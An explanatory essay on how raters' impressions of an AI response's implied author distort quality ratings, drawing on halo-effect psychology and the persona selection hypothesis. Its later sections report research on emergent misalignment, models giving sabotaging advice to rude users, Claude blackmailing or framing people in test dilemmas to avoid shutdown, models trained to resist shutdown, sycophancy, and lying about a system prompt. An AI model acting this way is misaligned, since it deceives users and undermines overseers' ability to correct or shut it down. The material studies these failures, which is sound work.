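# Separating the quality of an AI's output from the character it suggests in human ratings

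## How AI outputs are rated, and why one rating can contain two judgments

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots ask people to rate the systems' outputs. They use the ratings to find out which of two systems people prefer and to train the next one. Usually they ask the rater only how good the response is. But anyone who reads a response also forms some view of the sort of person who would write it, such as whether that person is patient or brusque, careful or sloppy, honest or eager to please. That view can raise or lower the score, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did.

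Psychologists noticed this problem a century ago in ratings of military cadets, and much of the evidence on its causes comes from studies of how people judge other people.

### From a rating to a trained model

In a preference comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Other raters score responses on a numerical scale, often from 1 to 5. Users of a finished product usually get only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the answer, which they can ignore.

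Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo observed in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) that a single overall score has become the standard form of human evaluation for open-ended tasks. Such a score is simple to collect but doesn't show how the rater arrived at it. To find out what influenced the scores, they had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers thought important. A separate group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how far each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are also easier to spot than factual errors, which take work to check, and the workers marking errors agreed more closely on refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on factual errors (0.64).

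Training requires far more ratings than people can supply, so developers often build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and is then used in place of the raters. The usual method for preference comparisons gives every response a number, its reward *r*, and assumes that raters pick response A over response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the rewards are equal, raters are expected to pick A half the time, and if A's reward is higher by 1, about 73% of the time. Developers train the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, then train the AI to produce responses with high rewards. Anything that influenced the raters will therefore influence the AI too, provided the reward model can detect it in the text.

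Ratings also affect the public more directly, through release decisions. Before replacing a chatbot with a new version, a developer can have raters compare answers from both and treat a clear majority of wins for the new version as a reason to release it. Although no single response matters much in such a test, a small, consistent preference for one manner of writing can decide the result.

### Four responses to one business plan

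Suppose a user wants to open a coffee cart and asks a chatbot to review the business plan before a meeting with the bank. The user expects to sell 120 cups a day at $4 each, 25 days a month. The plan lists monthly revenue as $21,000, but the correct figure is $12,000. Monthly costs are $13,000, so the plan shows a monthly profit of $8,000 when the cart would lose $1,000. Here are four possible responses.

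| Name | Response |
|---|---|
| Warm catch | You've clearly put real thought into this, and I can see why you're excited. One thing to fix before the bank sees it: 120 cups at $4 over 25 days comes to $12,000, not $21,000. With costs of $13,000 you'd lose $1,000 a month, so the price or the volume has to change. |
| Curt catch | Revenue is wrong. 120 × $4 × 25 = $12,000, not $21,000. Costs are $13,000. You lose $1,000 a month. Change the price or the volume. |
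| Warm miss | You've clearly put real thought into this, and I can see why you're excited. With revenue of $21,000 and costs of $13,000, you'd clear $8,000 a month. Before the bank sees it, you might add a line on winter sales. |
| Curt miss | Revenue $21,000, costs $13,000, profit $8,000 a month. Add a line on winter sales. |

Output quality is how well a response does what was asked, judged by whether its content is correct, complete, clear and useful. The user asked for a check of the plan, and the plan's central number is wrong, so the two responses that catch the error are much better on this measure than the two that miss it.

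Implied character is the traits and motives that a reader would attribute to whoever produced the response. A character cue is anything in the text, or in what raters hear about its source, that changes the implied character. The opening compliment and the bare "Revenue is wrong" are both cues. A label attributing the response to a bank's small-business adviser would also be one.

Some differences are harder to classify as quality or character. "You've clearly put real thought into this" sets a friendly tone, but it also makes a doubtful claim about the plan when revenue is off by $9,000. A rater could fairly mark it down as inaccurate. Quality is also defined partly by usefulness, which depends on the reader. A nervous first-time owner may stop reading after "Revenue is wrong," in which case the warm catch helps more. Another owner, with the bank meeting in ten minutes, is better off with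 the curt catch. Missing the error is also a character cue. Readers who spot the mistake may well take the curt miss as a sign of carelessness. They may suspect that the warm miss reflects something worse, sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Tone can therefore be relevant to quality, and content to character. Designers should worry about a narrower effect, spillover, which is the change in a quality rating caused by implied character when the content stays the same. Suppose raters are asked only whether the numbers in a response are right. The warm miss and the curt miss contain the same wrong numbers. If the warm one gets a higher accuracy score because its author seems kinder or more conscientious, the difference is spillover, and what users find helpful can't justify it.

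Ordinary data is rarely so clear. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the warm miss to the curt catch. They may never have done the multiplication, they may have noticed the error but thought encouragement mattered more, or the friendly opening may have made them trust the figures that followed. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the recorded choice is the same in all three. A reward model fitted to this comparison alone would score the warm miss about 0.41 higher than the curt catch whichever explanation was true.

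### Why readers infer character without being asked

Raters may judge character even when nobody asks them to, because people form impressions of others without deciding to. In *Stereotypes and Trait Inference* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Sherman traces this finding to a 1984 paper by Laraine Winter and James Uleman, which showed that people can infer traits from behavior without meaning to or realizing it. Psychologists call these spontaneous trait inferences.

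Demonstrating these inferences requires an indirect method, because asking people whether they inferred a trait would prompt them to infer one. Winter and Uleman tested memory instead. In experiments of this type, participants read sentences about what people did, such as carrying an old woman's groceries across the street, and later try to recall the sentences with the help of cue words. Some cues name the trait that the behavior implies ("helpful"), and others are only related in meaning to the sentence. Earlier memory research had found that a cue works well when it matches something the person stored at the time. If "helpful" brings the sentence back, the reader had probably thought of helpfulness while reading.

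A participant who recalls the groceries on seeing "helpful" at the test probably thought of helpfulness earlier, but might have worked backwards from the word without having thought of it before. Critics have faulted this method. When Bott, Brockmann and colleagues pooled the field's results in *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (2022), they left out every study that relied on it, a decision they made after reviewers had seen an earlier version of the analysis. The effect held up without those studies, with a moderate to large average of 0.59 standard deviations across 86 publications and 13,630 participants. If individual differences followed a bell curve, roughly seven participants in ten would be on the expected side of zero.

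The remaining methods look for effects of the inference on how well people do some other task. Inferring a trait can help them, for instance by letting them recognize the trait word sooner, or it can cause mistakes. In one test that relies on mistakes, participants see photographs of people, each with a description of something the person did. Later they see each photograph with a trait word and have to say whether that word appeared with it before. People who read about a man stepping on his girlfriend's feet as they danced tend to "remember" the word "clumsy," though it hadn't appeared with his photograph. Because the photograph is the reminder, the error suggests that they attached clumsiness to the man and didn't just associate the word with bad dancing. Bott and colleagues found larger effects in delayed tests like this one than in tests given straight after each sentence. Effects varied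 a good deal between studies. The researchers had expected culture to explain some of that variation, with stronger inferences in individualist countries, but it was not a significant factor.

None of this research is about chatbots. The meta-analysis covered only inferences about individual people, excluding those about animals and organizations. Participants also read descriptions of what someone did, whereas a rater reads the supposed author's own words. Still, a reply is a kind of behavior. A person might answer an excited beginner with "Revenue is wrong", and readers have a lifetime of practice in interpreting such replies. They probably interpret them the same way when the words come from a machine, though this is an extrapolation.

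Tone may be an especially strong trigger for inferences about character. *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences* (Zhang and Wang, 2018) reports two experiments in which Chinese undergraduates drew inferences more readily from behavior implying warmth or coldness than from behavior implying competence or incompetence. If raters work the same way, they will draw inferences more readily from the compliment in the warm miss than from the slip in arithmetic. *Spontaneous State Inferences* (Kruse, 2022) argues that people infer mental states from behavior at least as much as they infer personality, so a reader may think "this author wants to please me" as naturally as "this author is friendly." This is why the definition of implied character includes motives.

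People can also judge from an impression without recalling the evidence behind it. Sherman describes experiments in which participants who knew little about someone judged that person by recalling specific things the person had done. With more experience of the person, they relied on a stored impression instead. A group label could supply such an impression immediately. Participants who were told that a group consisted of engineers judged it on stereotypical traits without recalling what its members had done. A rater reading the two-hundredth response from a recognizable chatbot, or one who knows which company made it, may likewise rely on a stored impression.

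### The halo effect, true and illusory

Raters' impressions of an author do harm only when they affect the quality score, and raters have trouble keeping the two separate. The classic evidence is a 1920 study by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who named the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression or a single trait to shift ratings of other traits towards it.

Thorndike examined ratings that the US Army had collected on its officers and cadets. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of his figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of ratings are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) Intelligence and leadership may well be related, but it is harder to believe that intelligence and physique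 are related almost as closely. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability for officer work correlated on average .67 with flying ability, a highly specialized skill. The reference page CiteOriginal quotes Thorndike as concluding that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities."

He may well have been right, but correlations can't prove it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) complained in *The Halo Effect* that the many correlational studies since had failed to show that the effect even exists. People with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. Differences in raters' tastes can also make ratings of personality and looks correlate. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty men and admires brawn, and a drama student who likes wit and admires a lean, ascetic face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men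 lean, both raters' scores for likability and looks will correlate, although neither judgment has influenced the other.

Researchers therefore distinguish true halo, which is correlation between rated traits because they really go together, from illusory halo, which is correlation that the rater produces. Ratings nearly always contain some of each, as Eckes and Jin explain in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (2022), a study of how examiners mark essays. Criteria for judging an essay overlap because they all concern the same piece of work.

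An experimenter who controls the real correlation between traits can see how much of the correlation in ratings comes from the rater. In *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, Berman and Kenny (1976) had participants rate people on traits whose real correlation varied between conditions. Participants' assumptions about which traits belong together biased their ratings by about the same amount whatever the real correlation. The bias was as large in delayed ratings as in immediate ones.

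Both kinds of halo appear in the coffee-cart example. A rater who marks the curt miss low on both accuracy and carefulness shows true halo, since missing a $9,000 error is good evidence of carelessness. A rater who marks the warm miss higher on accuracy than the curt miss, because warm people seem conscientious, shows illusory halo. Spillover is illusory halo from the implied author to the quality score. Illusory halo can also run the other way, as when a correct answer makes its author seem nicer.

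Eckes and Jin, following earlier work by Fisicaro and Lance, list several ways halo can arise. The rater's general impression may affect the rating on every criterion. One striking feature, such as neat handwriting in an exam or an opening compliment in a chatbot's answer, may dominate the ratings. Or the rater may not understand how the criteria differ, and treat "accurate" and "helpful" as two words for "good." Clearer instructions could fix that last problem but might do little about a general impression.

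The effect also depends on how much the rater knows. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form, in which people guess at attributes they know little about, from a strong form, which alters judgments they have enough information to make independently. The user's plan contains everything needed to check the revenue figure, so in principle only the strong form could distort an accuracy rating. In practice, a hurried rater who skips the multiplication is guessing, with little besides tone to go on. Getting that rater to do the multiplication may remove the weak form, but the strong form would remain.

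Ratings of AI outputs do show some kind of halo effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked the misplaced response as irrelevant. They also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors, but confusion about the criteria would explain the result equally well. In both explanations, one aspect of quality affected the ratings of others, so the check doesn't show how much the character suggested by a response also affects ratings.

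Hiring more raters won't necessarily help. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, such as one rater's fatigue or another's dislike of exclamation marks. But Eckes and Jin point to a halo effect shared by raters, which arises when the same features of a performance influence all of them in the same way. If most people trust a friendly voice a little more than it deserves, the average of a thousand ratings will still include that extra trust.

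## Deciding whether a rating should count character at all

Spillover is an error only when the designer wants to measure quality alone. Some researchers think developers should want to measure more than quality. If a rater's view of the implied author helps predict how an AI will behave after training, discarding it loses useful information. A designer therefore has to decide whether to collect ratings of quality, of character, or of both separately before trying to keep the two judgments apart.

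### The best case for each choice

People can check quality. The revenue in the coffee-cart plan is $12,000 no matter who points it out, and two raters who disagree can work it out with a calculator. They can't settle whether "Revenue is wrong" is rude that way, because it would be rude in some offices and normal in others. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot can review a business plan needs to know how often it catches the error, and a score that mixes in friendliness doesn't show that. Rating content alone also gives the AI less to gain from a pleasant manner, which is much easier to produce than a correct answer.

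One reason to rate character is that people will only ever rate a tiny share of an AI's answers. A developer might collect ratings on 100,000 responses and then release a system that produces billions, so it needs a way to predict how the system will behave in all the other conversations. With people, we usually base such predictions on character. An employer who catches a bookkeeper lying about a lunch receipt starts to worry about the accounts. An accuracy rating gives a warm wrong answer and a curt wrong answer the same score, even if the first reflects flattery and the second carelessness. Those traits lead to different mistakes, and a flattering system's future mistakes will tend to be things users want to hear.

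Rating quality and character separately preserves information that a single score loses. Suppose a rater gives the curt response that catches the $9,000 error 5 for quality and 2 for character, and gives the warm response that misses it 1 for quality and 4 for character. The developer can decide that no amount of warmth makes up for missing the error, and can revise that decision next year without hiring the raters again. A developer who collected only an overall score can't do either. Separate ratings take more time per response, though, and because of the halo effect, a rater's judgment of one quality may influence the other. The developer also has to decide how to combine the ratings when choosing what to train on or release.

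### What sort of person would answer this way?

The most developed argument for considering character is in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It starts with how developers build a chatbot. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of novels, news articles, forum arguments and other text. Predicting what a character in a story will do next requires some grasp of what that character wants and believes, so the model becomes able to imitate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant," reinforcing the replies they like.

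The persona selection model, which despite its name is a hypothesis and not a piece of software, is that this later training mostly settles what sort of character the Assistant is. Training on a response makes the AI more like the sort of character who would give it. Marks and colleagues describe the process in terms of probability. The language model starts with many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with a response *y*, and hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict *y*:

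P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona)

The last term is how plausible the persona was before the example, and the term before it is how likely that persona is to answer *x* with *y*.

They contrast two questions that a person judging a response *y* to an input *x* could ask. The first is whether *y* is how we want the model to respond to *x*. The second is what sort of person we would take someone to be if we learned that they had responded to *x* with *y*. They recommend asking the second.

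Marks and colleagues' clearest example concerns the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user's conversation begins and may want to keep private. If a user asks to see it, the chatbot could reply "I do not have a system prompt" or "I'm sorry, I cannot disclose the contents of my system prompt." Both replies protect the instructions, so a developer who rates only confidentiality will score them equally. But the first reply is a lie, and the researchers predict that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They therefore prefer the open refusal.

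The example is a weaker argument for character ratings than it may seem. Output quality includes correctness, so a rater who knew about the system prompt would mark down the false denial anyway. Asking about character changes how much the falsehood matters, because what is only a minor factual error may be the most important thing about the response if it is judged as a lie. A rater who can't see the system prompt will miss the problem whichever question the designer asks.

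Experiments with insecure code make a stronger case, because the training examples had so little in common with the behavior that followed. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on bad behavior in a narrow setting produces bad behavior much more widely. Marks and colleagues explain it by considering who would write such code. That person could be malicious, enjoy sabotaging users, or just be sarcastic, and training on the code makes each of these descriptions more likely to fit the Assistant. They give the same explanation for another of Betley and colleagues' results, in which a model trained to use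 archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38.

Equally bad outputs may have very different effects as training examples. Suppose two programs contain equally serious security holes, but one looks like an oversight and the other looks deliberate. Raters judging only quality have no reason to score them differently. If the persona selection model is right, training an AI on the program that looks like sabotage will do far more damage to it.

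The same output can also suggest different characters depending on the request. Insecure code is evidence of malice if nobody wanted it to be insecure, but of ordinary helpfulness if the user asked for it. In a technique called inoculation prompting, researchers keep the insecure code unchanged but change the user's message to ask for it explicitly. Models trained on these examples don't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

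Raters therefore can't judge character without seeing the whole prompt. Suppose the coffee-cart user had written, "Pretend to be a friend who loves all my ideas, so I can practice ignoring praise." The warm miss would then be a decent performance, but a rater who saw only the response would mistake it for sycophancy.

### Could the hypothesis have explained the opposite result?

Marks and colleagues were explaining results they already knew, which raises the suspicion that their hypothesis would have fitted any result. A critic made this point in the online discussion of their post, arguing that most people who write insecure code mean no harm and don't know any better. If the trained model had stayed friendly, the critic said, supporters could have pointed to these well-meaning amateurs and counted the result as a success. The critic wanted to see predictions made in advance.

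Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary slips. The critic disagreed, saying that many poorly trained programmers write vulnerable code every day. Some of the examples used a command that lets anyone on the computer read, change or run a file. The critic found that harder to justify, but said that people sometimes do it to make error messages go away. Marks estimated that about a sixth of the examples involved this command, which nobody had requested. In another example, from an app handling medical histories and insurance details, the code loaded users' data with a function whose manual has a large red box warning against using it on untrusted data. Marks added that the model only had to fill in a few missing lines of each program, and that those lines always contained a vulnerability.

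Marks and the critic also disagreed about base rates, and each had a point. Suppose that one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, that malicious programmers leave a certain security hole half the time, and that everyone else leaves it 5% of the time. Only about 1% of the programmers who leave the hole are malicious, so the critic is right that nearly all of them are harmless. But that 1% is ten times the share of malicious programmers overall. Marks replied that experimenters compare the trained model with the same model before training, so the increase is what needs explaining. Marks added that broadly malicious behavior is quite rare even after such training.

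Marks also conceded that a model that stayed friendly would not have been strong evidence against the hypothesis. This can be consistent with treating emergent misalignment as strong evidence for it. If emergent misalignment had a 30% chance under the hypothesis and a 1% chance under rival views, observing it would favor the hypothesis by 30 to 1. Its absence would count only slightly against the hypothesis, because that outcome had a 70% chance under the hypothesis and a 99% chance under rival views. But nobody wrote such numbers down beforehand, so the critic's request for advance predictions still stands. The bird names are harder to explain away. The critic suggested that modern people might use archaic names for fun, but admitted that this was a stretch.

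Some evidence comes from inside language models, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ideas about programmers. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that was more active in these versions, and turning it up or down increased or reduced the misbehavior. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. This fits the idea that training had moved the Assistant towards a kind of character already represented in the model. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than features learned later, which would bias the evidence towards the earlier features.

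They also leave open how much of an AI's behavior its persona explains. They imagine a developer who trains an AI to keep users engaged. The AI might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems to be getting bored, even though none of the personas has that goal. Rating responses one at a time would not reveal that the system as a whole keeps people hooked, because each response could seem to come from a pleasant, honest author.

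### Whether the model learns what the reader infers

Marks and colleagues recommend asking what *we* would think of a person who gave the response. However, training depends on what the language model learns from the response, which may differ.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which readers would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person asking another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking help turns rude and insults the helper, who still sounds friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. All the characters were human. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote it.

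The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about topics such as medicine, home safety and finance, with another AI playing the user. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. GPT-4.1 without any of this training gave harmful advice to 0.3% of rude users, and a version trained only on harmless stories did so for 0.9%. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the same pattern, though even without the sabotage stories it gave harmful advice to rude users at a rate well above zero. This was partly because it sometimes abandoned safe advice after an insult, apparently treating the insult as a rejection of the advice.

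A human rater would be unlikely to see danger in these stories, because writing a spiteful character on request doesn't make the writer spiteful. But the model picked up the character's spite, when by that reasoning it should have learned to be a versatile author. The researchers note that influence from purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. A defender of that theory might answer that the model treats the Assistant as one of a larger class of helpful people, so anything it learns about them carries over. That would reconcile the theory with the result, but it wouldn't help the rater, who was thinking about the author of the story.

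Further experiments support that defense and make the rater's task look harder. The researchers had helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. The Assistant was more likely to adopt the habit of the helpful characters, who resembled it more. It also adopted more from characters with ties to universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters with ties to universities such as Northern Iowa. Few raters would think to worry about a character's university, especially since the universities played no part in the plots.

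One of the experiments does support rating more than the quality of the advice. In its stories, helpers always gave correct, helpful advice about spreadsheets and never said they disliked the work, but the narration described body language that suggested they did. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Rating only the quality of the advice would not have revealed what the model learned.

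These were small training sets of artificial stories, whereas most ratings concern replies in the Assistant's own voice. For those replies, the gap between what a reader infers and what a model learns may be narrower. Until a developer tests this, a character rating shows only how a reader sees the author. The developer could take responses of equal quality that raters judged very differently on character, train one copy of a model on each group, and check whether the copies differ as the raters would expect.

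### How far character training carries

Even if the raters are right about the character and the model learns what they expected, the case for rating character still depends on whether what it learns carries over to conversations unlike the ones in training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the company's AI, Claude, on fictional dilemmas in which it could do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or framing someone for a crime, to reach its goal or avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. Choosing training examples with the reward model they used in ordinary training worked even worse.

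The researchers then generated new responses that also avoided the misconduct but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation openly. Training on these cut the misconduct rate to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, so a rater asked only whether it had avoided the misconduct would have scored them the same. The sets differed in the reasons the AI gave, which are good evidence of character. But those reasons are also part of the content, so a broad quality rating could reward a clear and relevant explanation without judging the AI's character. The experiment is therefore a better argument against judging only what an AI does than against rating quality.

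Training on scenarios close to the test also failed to reduce misbehavior in separate audits covering other situations. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked better. About 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) matched the results of about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best in the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%.

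*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a smaller-scale version of the idea, in models with about 4 billion parameters. The researchers taught the models to put final answers in a box, to show concern for animals or to resist shutdown, and found that the behavior transferred better when training included the reason for it. Supplying reasons is not a safeguard in itself, since it also helped the models learn to resist shutdown, which developers would rather avoid.

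Other results suggest that a trained character can be tied to a particular name or setting. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. In December 2026, ten months after helping write the case for the persona selection model, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

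The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues looked for the methods that generalized best and found several that failed, while Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out. But the less well such training generalizes, the weaker the argument for rating character, because a lesson about honesty that applies only to questions about system prompts is worth little more than a rule about system prompts. Lindsey also reports a growing concern that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. If so, raters will find less evidence about motives in the text, and developers will need to examine the model's internals as well.

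On this evidence, character ratings are worth collecting for training to find responses that might teach something worse than their quality suggests, but not worth trading accuracy for.

### Apologies and expressions of sympathy

Quality and character are harder to separate when the user needs an apology than in the earlier cases, where they could be separated at least in principle. Suppose the chatbot gave the warm but wrong answer, and the user opened the coffee cart and came back three months later having lost $3,000. The chatbot might reply, "I'm so sorry you're going through this! You should be proud of yourself for trying." Or it might say, "I'm sorry. I told you the cart would make $8,000 a month. I should have checked the revenue figure, and you lost money because I didn't."

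Much of the difference is in the content. The blunter reply admits the mistake and takes responsibility for the loss, while the cheerful one treats the loss as bad luck. Raters can judge this without guessing what the author feels. But an apology is also supposed to convince the injured person that someone regrets what happened, and it fails if it reads like a form letter. A rater who marks down a reply for sounding insincere is judging how well it works as an apology. Removing that deduction as spillover would discard part of the quality being measured. Much the same is true of condolences and encouragement.

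Knowing the source of a response therefore matters here in a way it doesn't for arithmetic. "I know how hard this is" may comfort a user who thinks it came from someone whose own business failed, and annoy a user who knows software produced it. If users will know they are talking to an AI, raters should know it too. Otherwise the ratings will describe how well the words work coming from a person, which doesn't help a developer releasing a chatbot.

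Training on perceived sincerity is risky, however. Marks and colleagues consider a developer who finds out which emotional expressions users like best and trains for those, so that the AI always sounds eager to help and never frustrated, even with abusive users. A person who behaved like that would probably be hiding something. They suggest that the language model may therefore learn to portray the Assistant as hiding something too, and as more deceptive in general. This is a prediction, but the spreadsheet stories show that a model can pick up a dislike that its characters never voice. Rewarding apologies only for sounding sincere could produce an AI that is good at faking them.

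A reasonable compromise is to count sincerity as quality only when the request calls for emotional support or repair, and to score it separately from whether the reply admits and corrects the mistake. If a user asks for a check of their numbers and the reply misses an error but offers a heartfelt compliment, the compliment should earn no credit because it doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

### When raters cannot check the answer

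Character can also be relevant because the rater doesn't know the answer. Someone comparing two explanations of a rare disease may have no way to verify either. In daily life, people handle this by judging the speaker, which often works.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a judgment is worth. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers on some subject are correct, and that a trustworthy tone appears in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. A rater who notices the tone can then work out the chance that the answer is correct:

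P(correct | tone) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The tone raises the probability from 50% to 60%, so a rater who takes the tone into account will do better than one who ignores it and guesses.

If the developer trains the AI on these ratings, it will learn that a trustworthy tone earns higher scores. Tone is easy to add to a wrong answer, so it will become more common in both kinds. Once it appears in 80% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, it raises the probability only to about 53%. When it appears equally often in both, say in 90% of each, the calculation becomes:

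P(correct | tone) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The tone is now worthless as evidence, but raters and users may still trust it as much as before. The answers haven't become more accurate, and people are too confident in them.

Raters who can check an answer have little use for tone. Suppose a rater starts with even odds that the answer in the coffee-cart plan is correct, then checks the multiplication by a method that gives the right verdict 99% of the time. If the check finds the answer wrong, there is still a 1% chance that it is correct. If the rater had first raised the odds because of a trustworthy tone, that chance would be about 1.5%. The check changes the estimate far more than tone does, so money spent on raters with the right expertise, or on tools for checking, does more good than careful reading of tone.

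When raters have no way to check an answer's accuracy, a designer can let them record that they don't know. This is better than an accuracy score that actually reflects their judgment of the author. Their trust in the author may still be worth recording separately, as data on how people respond to the answer.

### Matching the rating to its purpose

The right choice depends mainly on what the developer will do with the score.

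| Purpose of the rating | What to rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how often an AI gets checkable tasks right, such as arithmetic or working code | Quality alone | The answer doesn't depend on who seems to have written it |
| Choosing a tone or personality for a product | Character alone, using responses of equal quality | How the author comes across is what the developer wants to know |
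| Looking for training examples that might teach deceit or malice | Character, with the full prompt visible | Outputs of equal quality may teach different lessons, and the request changes what they imply |
| Producing scores to train an AI | Both separately | Character may affect what the AI learns, but shouldn't hide errors |
| Deciding whether to release a new version | Both separately | A more likable version may also be less accurate |
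| Judging apologies and emotional support | Both separately, with perceived sincerity counted as quality | The reply has to be believable to do its job, and raters should know as much about its source as users will |
| Judging claims that ordinary raters can't verify | Quality alone, rated by experts or with checking tools | Tone is weak evidence, and training on it makes it weaker |

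## Experiments that keep the output the same and change what raters believe about its author

A designer who wants ratings of quality alone still needs to know how much raters' opinion of the author affects the score. The most direct way to find out is to show all raters the same output but tell them different things about who produced it. For example, half could be told that the curt reply about the coffee cart came from an adviser who wants the owner to succeed, and half that it came from a rival café. Both groups see the same arithmetic, so if their accuracy scores differ, the cause must be what they believed about the author.

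Psychologists ran experiments of this kind with human authors in the 1970s. Most of the experiments with AI instead change whether raters think a person or a machine wrote the text, and their results conflict.

### A warm teacher and a cold one

Nisbett and Wilson criticized correlational studies and ran an experiment instead. They filmed two interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a noticeable accent. He was enthusiastic and respectful of his students in one interview and cold in the other, where he said he gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

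Liking averaged 5.48 on an 8-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one, and the other ratings followed the same pattern. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was about evenly split on whether his accent was appealing or irritating, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

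The teacher might have smiled more in the warm version. To check, the researchers showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. A silent video can't show whether he softened his accent, so the result for his accent is less secure. The students were also rating how the features would make them feel, which is a matter of taste. An accent can be more annoying in someone you dislike, and students who report that aren't making a mistake. Accuracy isn't a matter of taste, so a rater's accuracy score for an answer shouldn't depend on how much they like its author.

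The students didn't notice that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether it had, most said no. They asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that all three had made them like him less. They had the direction of influence backwards, because the experimenters had changed how likable he was and left those features alone. (The researchers allow that the features may have been unattractive to begin with, in which case the cold group was partly right and the warm group was wrong to think them neutral.) Most students stuck to their denials when pressed afterwards, some heatedly, so a designer can't find out whether spillover happened by asking the raters.

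In that experiment the warmth came from the teacher's own words, but a description can have a similar effect. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, participants heard in advance that a lecturer was either warm or cold. Those told he was warm judged him a more effective teacher, and also more sociable and humorous. Introducing him as a professor of physical education rather than social psychology made no difference.

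### Essays, a famous name and a piece of candy

Like AI raters, the male students in an early experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall in 1974 judged a piece of work, in this case an essay attributed to a woman. According to Hill (1974), the essay came with a photograph of its supposed writer, either an attractive or an unattractive woman. The students rated the essay higher when they thought the attractive woman had written it. Nisbett and Wilson report that the difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

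Landy and Sigall could see that the photograph mattered more for bad writing than for good because they varied the quality of the essay as well as beliefs about its author, an arrangement known as a crossed design. If AI ratings follow the same pattern, believing that the author is likable will raise the score of the warm reply that misses the $9,000 error more than the score of the warm reply that catches it. However, all the judges were men and all the supposed writers were women, and good looks are not a trait of character. The experiment shows that irrelevant facts about an author can change ratings of a text, but it is a poor guide to how much an author's honesty or kindness would change them.

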